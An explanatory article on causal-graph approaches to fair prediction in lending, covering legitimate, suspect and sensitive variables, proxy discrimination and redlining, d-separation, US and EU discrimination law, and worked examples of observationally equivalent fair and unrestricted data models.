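# Causal-Graph Models of Fair Prediction: Legitimate, Suspect and Sensitive Variables

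## Why does removing race or sex from a model not make its predictions fair?

Lenders, insurers and universities use statistical models to predict how people will fare, and many legal systems forbid them to treat people differently by race or sex. Causal-graph models of fair prediction are one way to work out what such a ban requires of a model. An analyst draws the variables as points and the links between them as arrows, decides which links should count, and derives a prediction that uses only those links.

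Johnson, Foster and Stine (2016), in *Impartial Predictive Modeling*, use the example of a bank setting the interest rate on a loan to ask what makes a prediction fair. The bank has records of earlier borrowers' education, address and race, and of whether they defaulted. It uses these records to estimate how likely a new applicant is to default.

Johnson and colleagues ask whether a model's estimates are fair, which is the main subject here. This question is easily confused with whether the bank's past decisions were fair and whether its data are fair. Past decisions were unfair if, for example, loan officers turned away Black applicants whom they would have accepted had they been white. The data may be unfair even if they are accurate, because a record of education reflects a school system that may have served some children badly. The three questions can have different answers. A bank that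 has always lent fairly may still hold data shaped by discrimination in schooling, and a bank that discriminated in the past may correct for it in the estimates it computes today.

### What a model without race still predicts

If we delete race from the records before fitting a model, race is no longer an input, so the estimate for an applicant cannot change with the applicant's race. Johnson and colleagues call this property indifference and reject it as a definition of fairness for two reasons. It rules out affirmative action, which many people think fairness demands, and a model can be indifferent to race and still discriminate.

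The outcome Y is 1 if an applicant defaults and 0 if they repay, and x is the applicant's recorded characteristics. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is the conditional expectation E[Y | x], which is the average outcome among people who share those characteristics. In *Classification* (2023), Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan liken it to a "statistical lookup table" that gives the default rate for each combination of characteristics.

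Now let s stand for race, and leave it out of x. A standard identity, the law of total expectation, gives the prediction that remains:

E[Y | x] = Σₛ E[Y | x, s] · P(s | x)

*Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2025) uses this identity to show why an insurer's prices can depend on a characteristic that the insurer never enters into the model. The race-blind prediction is an average of the race-specific predictions, weighted by P(s | x), the racial make-up of the people who share the applicant's other characteristics. If x includes an address, the neighbourhood's racial make-up affects the price. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) says that the definition of such a price implicitly includes an inference about the protected characteristic.

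Suppose a town has two neighbourhoods, North and South, with 100 past borrowers in each. North has 90 borrowers from group A and 10 from group B, while South has 20 from A and 80 from B. In both neighbourhoods, 10% of group A and 20% of group B defaulted, so address makes no difference to the default rate within either group. If the bank removes group from its model, address becomes its only predictor, and the best prediction of default is 11% for North (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 20%) and 18% for South (0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 20%).

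The average prediction is now 12.3% for group A and 17.2% for group B. Removing the group variable has cut the gap between the groups from ten points to about five. It has also raised the estimate for a group A member who lives in South from 10% to 18%, because the model now averages them with their neighbours.

Demographic parity requires the average prediction to be the same for every group. The race-blind model fails this requirement, but parity is not obviously the right target. The bank could satisfy it by ignoring education and credit history and assigning everybody the town's overall default rate, 14.5%. Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, cite the related objection that a lender or employer could achieve parity by accepting the qualified applicants from one group and the same percentage of applicants from the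 other at random.

If the bank also deleted address, that would help in a town with two neighbourhoods and no other data. With more variables it would not be enough, because variables that each correlate weakly with race or sex can together predict it well. Barocas and colleagues give the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which in the United States had a small correlation with being female. A whole browsing history can be a good predictor of someone's sex, even though one such visit is a poor one. Dwork and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, call this redundant encoding. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) reports a similar finding for mortgages. Gillis trained a model to predict race from the variables that US lenders disclose, and found that together they predict race better than zip code does. Gillis concluded that regulators should look at the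 outcomes a model produces instead of searching for individual proxies.

Johnson and colleagues also point out that without the sensitive variable, a bank can't correct its estimates or even check them. Baer and colleagues add that including race or sex can make a model fairer when the same characteristic means different things in different groups.

Deleting a sensitive characteristic such as race avoids this kind of harm only when the outcome is independent of that characteristic given the other variables, a condition stated by Zhang and colleagues. E[Y | x, s] is then the same for every value of s, so the weights in the formula make no difference and the race-blind prediction carries nothing over from race. Even then, the other variables may be products of discrimination, as address has been in American lending.

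### Redlining

Federal Reserve History's *Redlining* (2023) defines redlining as refusing people credit because of where they live, even if they personally qualify. The word comes from colour-coded maps that marked supposedly hazardous neighbourhoods in red. Johnson and colleagues reproduce one of Birmingham, Alabama, from the 1930s. A lender who followed such a map did not need to ask about an applicant's race and could describe the policy as one about places, but the policy denied loans mainly to Black inner-city neighbourhoods.

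This summary simplifies the history, which involved two federal agencies. The Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC) refinanced distressed mortgages during the Depression and drew the surviving maps, which graded neighbourhoods in more than 200 cities. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insured mortgages from private lenders. *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s* (Fishback, Rose and colleagues, 2021) uses over 16,000 loans from the two programmes in Baltimore, Peoria and Greensboro. The HOLC had made 90% of its loans before its mapping project began in 1935, and the share that went to Black borrowers was close to their share among homeowners. The FHA largely excluded core urban neighbourhoods and Black borrowers from the start. It graded neighbourhoods by its own method, and its pattern of insurance hardly changed once the HOLC maps existed. According to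 the Chicago Fed's *Revisiting How Two Federal Housing Agencies Propagated Redlining in the 1930s* (2022), the researchers found only 25 Black households in Baltimore with FHA-insured loans between 1935 and 1940, compared with hundreds of HOLC loans to Black borrowers.

Not everyone accepts that the HOLC maps had so little effect. Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder (2021), in *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps*, compared neighbourhoods across the maps' boundaries and concluded that the maps lowered home ownership and house values and increased segregation in later decades. Fishback and colleagues consider the evidence that private lenders could consult the maps in the 1930s extremely weak. If the long-run effects are real, it is unclear how they came about, but the FHA's exclusions do not depend on the answer.

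It matters for prediction that race influenced the ratings rather than correlating with them by chance. The FHA's 1938 Underwriting Manual warned of the "infiltration of inharmonious racial groups" as a credit risk, so a neighbourhood's grade partly reflected who lived there or might move in. The grade was also an imprecise indicator of race. Almost all African Americans in the mapped cities lived in areas that the HOLC shaded red, but so did half of the white residents of the major cities, who were in the same position as the group A borrowers in South.

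Congress outlawed racially motivated redlining in the Fair Housing Act of 1968. Statisticians have since broadened the term. Johnson and colleagues use it for discrimination through any variable associated with a sensitive one, not just location.

### Reading a graph

Whether it is safe to leave a variable out depends on what it would add to the variables that stay in. The technical notion is conditional independence. A and B are conditionally independent given C if, for someone who already knows C, learning B does not change the probability of A:

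P(A | B, C) = P(A | C)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) also gives an older phrase for this, that C "screens off" B from A.

With more than a few variables there are too many such statements to keep in one's head, and a graph is a compact way to store them. A directed acyclic graph, or DAG, consists of variables joined by arrows, with no route along the arrows that leads from a variable back to itself. Johnson and colleagues illustrate the idea with four variables from university admissions: tutoring, score on the SAT (a standardised test for American applicants), IQ and admission. A simple graph on these variables has four arrows:

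- tutoring → SAT score
- IQ → SAT score
- SAT score → admission
- IQ → admission

Tutoring affects admission only through the score, while IQ affects it both through the score and directly, perhaps because a higher IQ helps in an interview.

A path is any sequence of arrows that connects two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Whether a path transmits association depends on which variables one conditions on. Conditioning on a variable means holding it fixed by comparing only people with the same value. The rule for determining which paths transmit association is called d-separation, and it needs only three patterns.

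In a chain such as tutoring → SAT score → admission, conditioning on the middle variable blocks the path. Among applicants with the same score, whether they were tutored makes no difference to admission along this path.

In a fork, such as SAT score ← IQ → admission, the middle variable is a common cause of the other two. It makes them associated even if neither influences the other, and conditioning on it blocks the path.

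A collider behaves in the opposite way. In tutoring → SAT score ← IQ, the score is a collider because two arrows meet at it, and the path transmits no association unless we condition on the score or one of its effects. If two applicants both scored 1400 and only one had a tutor, the other probably has the higher IQ. So even if tutoring and IQ are unrelated among all applicants, they are negatively related among applicants with the same score.

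A set of variables d-separates two others if conditioning on the set leaves every path between them blocked. The two are then conditionally independent given the set. For tutoring and admission, conditioning on the SAT score blocks the chain tutoring → SAT score → admission. But it also opens the path tutoring → SAT score ← IQ → admission, because the score is a collider there. Among applicants with equal scores, tutored ones will tend to have lower IQs and therefore a lower chance of admission. Conditioning on IQ as well blocks the second path, so tutoring and admission are conditionally independent given SAT score and IQ, the example Johnson and colleagues give.

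The records often lack a variable that belongs in the graph. If an unrecorded variable affects two recorded ones, it is called a latent common cause. Johnson and colleagues draw it as a dashed edge between the two, where other authors use a double-headed arrow. Suppose that parents' schooling affects both a child's IQ and the chance that the child has a tutor. A dashed edge then joins tutoring and IQ. This edge causes little trouble, because conditioning on IQ blocks the new paths to admission. A dashed edge between tutoring and admission is a bigger problem. If family wealth pays for the tutor and also for a donation that impresses the admissions office, that path has no recorded variable between tutoring and admission, so conditioning on recorded variables cannot block it.

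Two variables can be independent even when open paths connect them, though blocking every path guarantees independence. If mostly students with lower IQs hire tutors, the boost from tutoring could exactly offset the effect of their lower IQs, and tutoring would look unrelated to admission despite the open paths between them. Baer and colleagues consider exact cancellation unusual unless someone has built the example to produce it. The assumption that it does not occur is called faithfulness.

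Johnson and colleagues expressly use the graph only as shorthand for conditional independence, though many authors read the arrows as claims about causes. The narrower reading is enough for them because their question is about estimates. What the bank's model would predict for the same applicant with a different race can be found by changing that entry and running the model again. It is far harder to find out how the applicant's life would have gone had their race been different. That requires a structural causal model, which has an equation for each variable.

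Even without a causal reading, the admissions graph shows how an irrelevant variable can look relevant. If IQ is missing from the records, tutoring helps predict admission among applicants with equal scores, even though no arrow runs from tutoring to admission. Race can help predict default in the same way, because the bank has no record of another relevant variable, such as savings. For this reason, *Impartial Predictive Modeling and the Use of Proxy Variables* (Johnson and colleagues, 2022 revision) holds that fairness can be defined precisely only when every relevant variable is recorded.

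## What makes a variable legitimate, suspect or sensitive?

Even with complete records, a bank would have to decide what each variable may contribute to its estimates. Johnson and colleagues sort the variables into three classes:

- Sensitive variables (s), such as race and sex, are characteristics that are not, or ought not to be, grounds for the prediction.
- Legitimate variables (x), such as credit history, may affect the prediction even if their distribution differs between groups.
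- Suspect variables (w), such as address, are informative, but either their link with a sensitive variable seems to result from discrimination or they may stand in for that variable.

Correlation with race cannot tell a legitimate variable from a suspect one, and a lender could use either kind for redlining.

The definition of a sensitive variable contains a factual claim ("are not") and a moral one ("ought not to be"). The moral claim can hold even when the factual one fails, so race remains sensitive even if a bank finds that it predicts default. Hellman (2025) points out in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* that race and sex help predict many outcomes that banks and employers care about, and that the law restricts their use anyway.

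The class of a variable also depends on the task. In lending, where someone lives is suspect. In an example from Johnson and colleagues, universities compare applicants' SAT scores region by region. Here the applicant's home state is sensitive and the score is suspect, because states differ in their education budgets and in how much their schools prepare students for the test. The moral judgment lies in how people label the variables, since the same statistical methods also work where no moral question arises, as when analysts treat the batch as the "sensitive" variable to remove differences between batches of data.

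### Benign and prejudicial association

Johnson and colleagues separate legitimate variables from suspect ones by asking why a variable is associated with group membership. Suppose that group A has more schooling on average than group B. If this is because families in group A put more weight on education and pass this on to their children, Johnson and colleagues call the association benign, and education is legitimate. The association is prejudicial, and education is suspect, if the difference arose because universities used to turn away members of group B.

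Both histories can give the bank the same data, in which education and group are correlated. The analyst cannot tell from the data alone which history is true and has to learn it from another source.

The same variable may therefore belong to different classes in different countries. Johnson and colleagues contrast Finland, whose school system aims to give children equal opportunity wherever they grow up, with the United States, where school quality varies widely. A Finnish bank could reasonably treat education as legitimate, while an American bank might have to treat it as suspect, even if education predicted repayment equally well in both countries.

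The comparison is an illustration, and Johnson and colleagues don't measure how much schools contribute to any gap between groups in either country. Even in Finland, equal schools would not settle the matter, because a family's attitude to education may itself be a legacy of earlier exclusion. The test doesn't specify how far back to trace the causes.

A variable can also be suspect for more than one reason. Living on a certain street does not make anyone better at repaying a loan, so address is informative only because it is correlated with things the bank has not recorded, such as education. The worry is that it is correlated with race as well. Education may well help a person earn more and repay, so if it is suspect in the United States, that is because of how people came to have it or lack it. Address is open to both objections, but either one is enough to make a variable suspect, and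 each calls for different evidence to clear it. One would clear education by looking at the history of access to schools, and address by showing that it gives the bank information about something legitimate and not about race.

### Formal and substantive equality of opportunity

An older disagreement in political philosophy underlies the two kinds of association. Formal equality of opportunity requires that anyone be allowed to apply for a benefit and that it go to the applicants with the most merit, which in lending means the lowest risk. Substantive equality of opportunity also requires that everyone have had a genuine chance to acquire that merit.

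Johnson and colleagues illustrate the difference between formal and substantive equality with a rigid caste system in which only the upper caste has the time and money to educate its children. The society satisfies formal equality because members of the lower caste may apply for any position and selectors judge every applicant purely on merit. Yet the positions always go to the upper caste, so the society fails substantive equality.

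If every association is benign, formal equality is enough, and the non-sensitive variables can all count as legitimate. Someone who thinks the associations are prejudicial will want substantive equality and treat the same variables as suspect. There is a similar division in American civil rights law. The anti-classification principle bars the government from sorting people by race, openly or covertly, while the anti-subordination principle is that laws should not perpetuate the low status of a disadvantaged group.

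Whether a variable is treated as legitimate or suspect can have large effects on individuals. In a loan example from Johnson and colleagues, an applicant with little education belongs to the group that is better educated on average. If education is legitimate, the applicant's estimated risk of default is 45.5%. If education is suspect, the estimate rises to 53.5%, because the model now compares the applicant with their own group's average, which is higher than the overall average. For an applicant from the other group with equally little education, the same change lowers the estimate from 45.5% to 39%.

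A private bank can argue for the formal standard even where schooling has been unfair, because it did not run the schools and cannot change them. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a state-owned bank might choose the substantive standard for the same data, since a government can give up some profit for fairness. On this view, a variable's label depends partly on who makes the prediction and what that institution is responsible for.

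### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law has two theories of discrimination, which began in employment law under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act and later spread to other fields. Disparate treatment is direct discrimination based on a protected characteristic. Disparate impact is discrimination through another variable that disproportionately affects a protected group. A bank that raises its estimates for Black applicants because they are Black engages in disparate treatment. If it raises them for everyone in certain neighbourhoods, the result may be disparate impact.

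Fagan explains in *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* that a lender may lawfully keep a policy with an adverse impact if it serves a legitimate business need that could not be met by less disparate means. US law forbids lenders to refuse credit because of marital status. Suppose a lender's model uses applicants' surname changes and number of joint bank accounts, which predict default only because they reveal who is divorced. If another variable, unrelated to marital status, predicted default equally well, the lender would have a less discriminatory alternative. Fagan imagines that a record of military service might be such a variable.

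In practice the business necessity defence may protect almost any accurate model. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) reviews several legal scholars who expect firms to meet this defence easily, because a model's variables are chosen for how well they predict the outcome. If accuracy alone proves business necessity, every suspect variable that improves accuracy becomes legitimate. Tschantz also cites a stricter proposal from Grimmelmann and Westreich that would require an employer to explain why its model works and show that it does not merely use some variables in place of race.

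Since 2025, US federal agencies have been abandoning disparate impact. An executive order of April 2025 required them to remove it from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* by the National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the change. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, deleted the "effects test" that had been in it since 1977. The bureau adopted the rule as proposed after receiving roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The rule took effect on 21 July.

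The Federal Trade Commission followed in August. It argued that disparate-impact cases exceed its authority and effectively force companies to make decisions based on race, Law360 reported in *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

The CFPB changed its regulation but not the statute, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) describes it as unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the rule on 29 October 2026, as Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

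The federal government still objects to some proxies, however. Hellman quotes a July 2025 memorandum in which the Attorney General warned universities and other recipients of federal money about neutral criteria that serve as proxies for protected characteristics. According to the memorandum, such criteria are unlawful if someone designs or applies them intending to advantage or disadvantage people based on those characteristics. Federal policy in 2026 therefore depends on intent, and a bank that uses address simply because it predicts default has much less to fear from federal regulators than it did two years earlier.

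European Union law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, and intent matters less there. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral criterion that puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice considered a case about a Bulgarian electricity company that had installed its meters about six metres up, out of reach, in a mainly Roma district. The court held that a shopkeeper there who was not Roma could also complain of discrimination, because the measure harmed her along with her neighbours.

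EU data-protection law also makes correction harder, because it in principle prohibits processing sensitive personal data such as ethnic origin, which a bank needs to check or adjust its estimates.

### Other names for the distinction

Several researchers make a similar distinction in different terms. Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders make it when studying automated decisions, Salimi and colleagues when repairing biased databases, Jackson when measuring health disparities, and Plečko and Bareinboim when analysing fairness with causal graphs.

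| Researchers | Variables that may explain a difference between groups | Remaining non-sensitive variables |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | Legitimate | Suspect |
| Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders | Explanatory | Not explanatory |
| Salimi and colleagues | Admissible | Inadmissible |
| Jackson | Allowable | Non-allowable |
| Plečko and Bareinboim | Business necessity | Outside the business-necessity set |

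The terms have slightly different implications. "Explanatory" suggests that statistics could settle whether a variable is legitimate, while "allowable" and "admissible" imply that someone must decide what to permit. "Business necessity" comes from the legal defence and has the same weakness, since a firm may consider many things necessary. In the causal accounts, the labels apply to pathways through the graph as well as to single variables.

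An analyst can also declare too many variables legitimate. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) discusses conditional statistical parity, which requires decisions to be independent of the sensitive variable among people with the same legitimate characteristics. The more variables the analyst declares legitimate, the easier this requirement is to meet, until it becomes superficial. A single label is also inadequate for some variables, because they are both a reasonable predictor of risk and, separately, a proxy for race, as the same paper notes in examining a commercial tool for predicting reoffending.

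### What makes something a proxy?

"Proxy" has no settled meaning, so defining a suspect variable as a proxy for a sensitive one does not make clear which variables are suspect. In 2016, Johnson and colleagues applied the term to variables that have no direct influence on the outcome once all the relevant information is known. In the abstract of their 2022 revision, they apply it to any variable associated with both the protected characteristic and the outcome. By the later definition, credit history is a proxy for race wherever it differs between racial groups.

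Tschantz breaks the idea of proxy discrimination into parts. The first is whether a variable can be a proxy for race, meaning that it can help to recreate race. The others are whether the model uses that variable, whether it uses race itself, whether its predictions correlate with race, and whether it uses the variable because of its link with race. Tschantz finds no combination of these conditions that is clearly both necessary and sufficient. The more of them that hold, and the more strongly, the more reasonable it is to speak of proxy discrimination.

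Correlation with a sensitive attribute is not enough to make a variable a proxy for it. A genetic test for the sickle-cell variant correlates with race, but a doctor who uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia is not using it as a proxy for race, because the test is far more closely related to the disease than race is.

One practical check is to fit the model with and without the sensitive variable. In the town with two neighbourhoods, the gap between North and South disappears once the model includes group, so address predicted default only because it revealed group. Fagan's surnames and joint accounts also stop adding to the prediction once the lender includes marital status.

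The check can mislead when two variables carry the same information. Tschantz describes a case in which two variables are identical to each other and to the outcome. Ridge regression, which spreads weight across related variables, gives each a coefficient of 0.5 when both are included and 1 when the other is left out. An auditor could conclude that each is a proxy for the other, and needs knowledge of the subject to decide which of them matters.

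In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) use the idea behind this check to define a proxy as a variable that is useful to the decision-maker because of its link with the protected characteristic. Their example is a life insurer that is barred from using genetic information but notices who belongs to a Facebook group for people with a genetic disease. Membership predicts claims only because it reveals who is likely to carry the gene.

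Hellman accepts that this example involves a proxy but objects that the definition leaves out redlining, the most familiar case in the subject. Under the definition, a proxy for race must lose its predictive power once race is known. Zip code usually fails this test because it also correlates with income and wealth, so it predicts repayment even among people of the same race. The town's address variable met the definition only because the example made address irrelevant within each group.

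A historical definition counts a variable as a proxy if past discrimination explains its link with the protected characteristic, which is close to what Johnson and colleagues mean by a prejudicial association. Under this definition, zip code is again a proxy. Membership in the Facebook group is not, since people with a genetic disease would seek each other's company even in a society that had never mistreated them.

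Under US constitutional law, discrimination depends on intention. In 1979 the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave veterans preference for state jobs when 97.7% of veterans were men. The court held that this was not sex discrimination unless the legislature had acted "because of" the harm to women and not merely in spite of it. By that standard, neither the Facebook group nor zip code is a proxy unless somebody chose it to exclude people.

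Hellman thinks that all these definitions describe real uses of the word "proxy" and that the word's meaning can't decide between them. The useful question is when we should treat a decision based on one characteristic as if it were based on another. The answer depends on what discrimination is and why some characteristics deserve protection, and people disagree about both. Hellman herself thinks that using race or sex is especially likely to demean people. On her view, a hiring model that marks down graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, uses a proxy for sex because excluding them expresses much the same thing as excluding women. Zip code is a less clear proxy for race, but a plausible one because the public remembers redlining. Being the first in one's family to attend college is not a proxy for race on this view, even if a university favours such applicants to admit more Black and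 Latino students.

If Hellman is right, calling address a proxy, in the sense that matters, is already a judgment about how we should treat it, so an analyst cannot first establish that it is a proxy and then infer that it is suspect. Using a proxy in Hellman's sense also needs as strong a justification as using race itself, whereas in Johnson and colleagues' scheme a suspect variable may still contribute to the estimate in a restricted way.

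### Who assigns the labels?

Johnson and colleagues describe their project as "descriptive, not normative." They leave the classification of variables to causal inference, social science and ethics, and take the resulting labels as given.

This division of labour is useful partly because a statistician has no special authority to say whether American schools are fair. The framework also lets people who disagree about schools agree on what follows from each view, and it requires a bank that calls its model fair to reveal which variables it has declared legitimate.

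It works less well if the experts cannot supply the labels. Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, show how this can happen with the Adult data, a standard set of records for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They ran three causal discovery procedures, which are algorithms that try to infer the arrows of a graph from patterns in the data. All three received the same variables:

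- The PC algorithm found a direct arrow from sex to income, along with indirect routes through marital status, relationship, class of work and weekly hours.
- Greedy Equivalence Search kept a direct path from sex to income and found no directed path from race.
- Fast Causal Inference left most of the arrows unresolved. Of race, sex, age and marital status, only marital status had a fully directed path to income.

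An analyst who ran only the second procedure might report that race has no effect on income. Zanna and colleagues warn against this because the data don't directly record discrimination, inherited wealth or unequal access to education, and an arrow can be missing from a graph even when the influence exists.

They propose that a Causal Card accompany any such analysis. It records the fairness claim, the graphs considered, the main assumptions and omissions, how far the finding depends on them, how well supported it is, and what the institution did in response. On their card for the Adult data, they rate the evidence "assumption-sensitive / unresolved" and advise against any categorical claim based on one graph. The card also lists variables whose meaning is disputed, including education, occupation and marital status. Marital status is also listed among the characteristics that may need protection,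 so even whether a variable is sensitive can be uncertain.

The example is a demonstration, not an audit. Zanna and colleagues don't claim that the three graphs are equally credible, and they haven't tested whether a card would change anyone's decision. But the example does separate two kinds of dispute that the word "contested" tends to lump together. Better data might answer the factual question of whether sex affects income through occupation. Even if everyone agreed on the graph, they would still face the moral question of whether a lender may rely on differences in occupation that arose in this way.

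Leaving classification to other disciplines is therefore a reasonable division of work, but it does not give a bank everything it needs. Social scientists may be unable to say how much of a gap in education is due to unequal schools. Even if they could, schools would probably explain only part of the gap, and none of the labels fits a variable whose association is partly benign and partly prejudicial. Ethicists disagree about how much a lender owes to people their schools failed. Meanwhile, the bank has to set an interest rate, and it has a financial reason to call its most predictive variables legitimate.

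Zanna and colleagues would have domain experts, auditors, lawyers and the people affected help judge which influences are permissible, so at least the bank would not decide alone. The bank could also compute its estimates under each disputed label and publish both. For the applicant with little education in Johnson and colleagues' example, the estimated risk would differ by eight percentage points depending on whether education is labelled legitimate or suspect. Someone would still have to choose which estimate to use when setting the interest rate.

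## What do the observed, unrestricted and fair data models assume?

Johnson and colleagues draw three graphs to show what the variables' labels imply about the bank's data. One covers the variables the bank has recorded, and the other two give competing accounts of the full information behind those records. They draw all three graphs separately for legitimate variables, for suspect variables and for both together.

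### Legitimate variables only

In the simplest case, the bank treats every non-sensitive variable as legitimate. Some of these variables are in its records (xₒ) and some are not (xᵤ). Education and credit history might belong to xₒ. Johnson and colleagues' examples of xᵤ are drug use, which a bank could in principle find out about, and the borrower's income during the loan, which nobody can know in advance. As before, s is the sensitive variable and Y is default.

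- The observed data model has three points, s, xₒ and Y, with a link between every pair.
- The unrestricted data model adds xᵤ and links it to the other three, so every pair is again linked.
- The fair data model has the same four points but no link between s and Y.

Removing that link expresses what Johnson and colleagues call the fairness assumption, that sensitive variables "are not or ought not be a relevant source of variability or merit." As an equation, it is:

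P(Y | s, xₒ, xᵤ) = P(Y | xₒ, xᵤ)

Given all the legitimate information about an applicant, learning the applicant's race does not change the probability of default. In the graph, every path from s to Y now runs through xₒ or xᵤ, so conditioning on xₒ and xᵤ blocks them all. The groups may still default at different rates because they may differ in education or income.

A link in such a graph allows two variables to be related but does not require it, so only the missing links are assumptions. The observed and unrestricted models have no missing links, so they imply no conditional independencies and fit any distribution of their variables. Geiger and Pearl (2013) prove in *On the Logic of Causal Models* that every directed acyclic graph has some distribution with exactly the independencies the graph implies. For a fully connected graph, such a distribution has no independencies.

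The observed and unrestricted models therefore differ only in that the second includes xᵤ. Adding xᵤ does not restrict the records, but the fairness assumption cannot be stated without it. The fair model is the special case of the unrestricted model in which the direct link from s to Y is zero. Johnson and colleagues describe the unrestricted model as one in which the groups have different risks even given full information, but the graph allows such a difference without requiring it.

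### Adding suspect variables

If the bank treats its recorded non-sensitive variables as suspect, w replaces xₒ. The observed model links s, w and Y to one another, and the unrestricted model adds xᵤ with all its links. In the fair model, neither s nor w has a link to Y, so only xᵤ is directly linked to default. If the bank has recorded both legitimate and suspect variables, the fair model keeps the link between xₒ and Y but removes the one between w and Y.

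| Recorded non-sensitive variables | Links missing from the fair model | Fairness assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | s to Y | P(Y \| s, xₒ, xᵤ) = P(Y \| xₒ, xᵤ) |
| Suspect | s to Y, w to Y | P(Y \| s, w, xᵤ) = P(Y \| xᵤ) |
| Both | s to Y, w to Y | P(Y \| s, w, xₒ, xᵤ) = P(Y \| xₒ, xᵤ) |

A suspect variable can still predict default in the bank's records, because it may be related to something in xᵤ. If address predicts default only because the bank has no record of education, address will not improve the prediction once the bank knows each applicant's education.

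The assumption is more plausible for address than for education. If education is suspect because universities once excluded group B, the fair graph has no link between education and default, even though education may help people repay their loans. One could defend the missing link by counting the skills and earnings that education brings as part of xᵤ, but that means treating them as legitimate even though the past exclusion affects them too.

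The data and the link between group and education look the same whether the association is benign or prejudicial. The label determines only whether education keeps its link to default.

### Two explanations of the same records

Johnson and colleagues invented records of 1,000 loans to compare different estimates. Among borrowers with little education, 50% of group B defaulted and 40% of group A, which is the better educated group on average. Suppose that the bank did not record who had a steady income. Here are two accounts of what it is missing:

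| Borrowers with little education | Group B | Group A |
|---|---|---|
| **Fair version** | | |
| Share with steady income | 40% | 60% |
| Default with steady income | 20% | 20% |
| Default without it | 70% | 70% |
| Overall default | 50% | 40% |
| **Unrestricted version** | | |
| Share with steady income | 50% | 50% |
| Default with steady income | 25% | 15% |
| Default without it | 75% | 65% |
| Overall default | 50% | 40% |

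In the fair version, income explains the whole gap in default rates. Group B defaults more often because fewer of its members have a steady income, and people with the same income have the same risk in either group. In the unrestricted version, the groups have the same incomes, but group B's default rate is ten points higher at each income level. The bank sees only the overall rates, which are the same in both versions. Johnson and colleagues call such models observationally equivalent.

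A fair version is easy to construct for other figures. Let a be the default rate without steady income and b the rate with it, both the same in every group. If a group's recorded default rate is r, the share of that group with steady income must be (a − r) / (a − b). Any a above both groups' recorded rates and any b below both works. For example, among the well-educated borrowers in the same data, 20% of group B and 10% of group A defaulted. Default rates of 30% without steady income and 5% with it would fit if 40% of group B and 80% of group A had steady income.

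We cannot even tell from the records which group is riskier at a given income. Suppose that, among the poorly educated, 30% of group B and 70% of group A have a steady income. Suppose also that in group B, 15% of people with a steady income and 65% of those without one default, while in group A the figures are 25% and 75%. The overall default rates are again 50% for group B and 40% for group A, but group A is now ten percentage points riskier at each level of income.

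The versions differ in why a bank would charge group B more. In the fair version, the bank uses group membership as a stand-in for income, which economists call statistical discrimination. Johnson and colleagues note that this is illegal even when the generalisation is accurate. In the unrestricted version, group membership would help the bank predict default even if it knew everyone's income.

This equivalence depends on income being unrecorded. Two graphs over the same variables are Markov equivalent if they imply the same conditional independencies. *What Is a Causal Graph?* (Dawid, 2024) explains that such graphs must have the same links, ignoring direction. The fair and unrestricted graphs differ by one link, so they are not Markov equivalent, and a bank that started recording income could tell the two versions in the table apart.

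### Can data refute the fairness assumption?

Whether the bank's records can count against the fairness assumption depends on what else the bank assumes about xᵤ.

Suppose the bank assumes that xᵤ is independent of s given xₒ. In the example, this means that equally educated members of the two groups are equally likely to have a steady income. For any distribution,

P(Y | s, xₒ) = Σ P(Y | s, xₒ, xᵤ) · P(xᵤ | s, xₒ)

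where the sum runs over the values of xᵤ. The fairness assumption lets us drop s from the first factor, and the assumption about xᵤ lets us drop it from the second. This leaves

P(Y | s, xₒ) = Σ P(Y | xₒ, xᵤ) · P(xᵤ | xₒ) = P(Y | xₒ)

so default must be independent of group among equally educated borrowers. The bank can check this, and default rates of 50% and 40% refute it, unless the gap is due to chance. To keep the fairness assumption, the bank has to accept that equally educated members of the two groups differ in something it has not recorded.

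The proof above does not apply if the groups are alike in the population as a whole but differ among people with the same education. *Fair Credit Scorer through Bayesian Approach* (2023) builds a credit model around an unrecorded trait, reliability in repaying a loan, and requires it to be independent of sensitive variables such as sex and age. Suppose that reliability is equally common in groups A and B, but group B has worse schools. If reliable people also get further in school, education is a collider between group and reliability. A member of group B is then probably more reliable than a member of group A with the same education. Reliability is therefore independent of group overall, but not among equally educated people.

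Combining this version with the fairness assumption gives the structure that Dawid describes as an instrumental variable problem, in which one variable (here group) affects the outcome only through another (education) and is independent of the unrecorded confounder (reliability). The records can still refute this combination, but only if they are more extreme.

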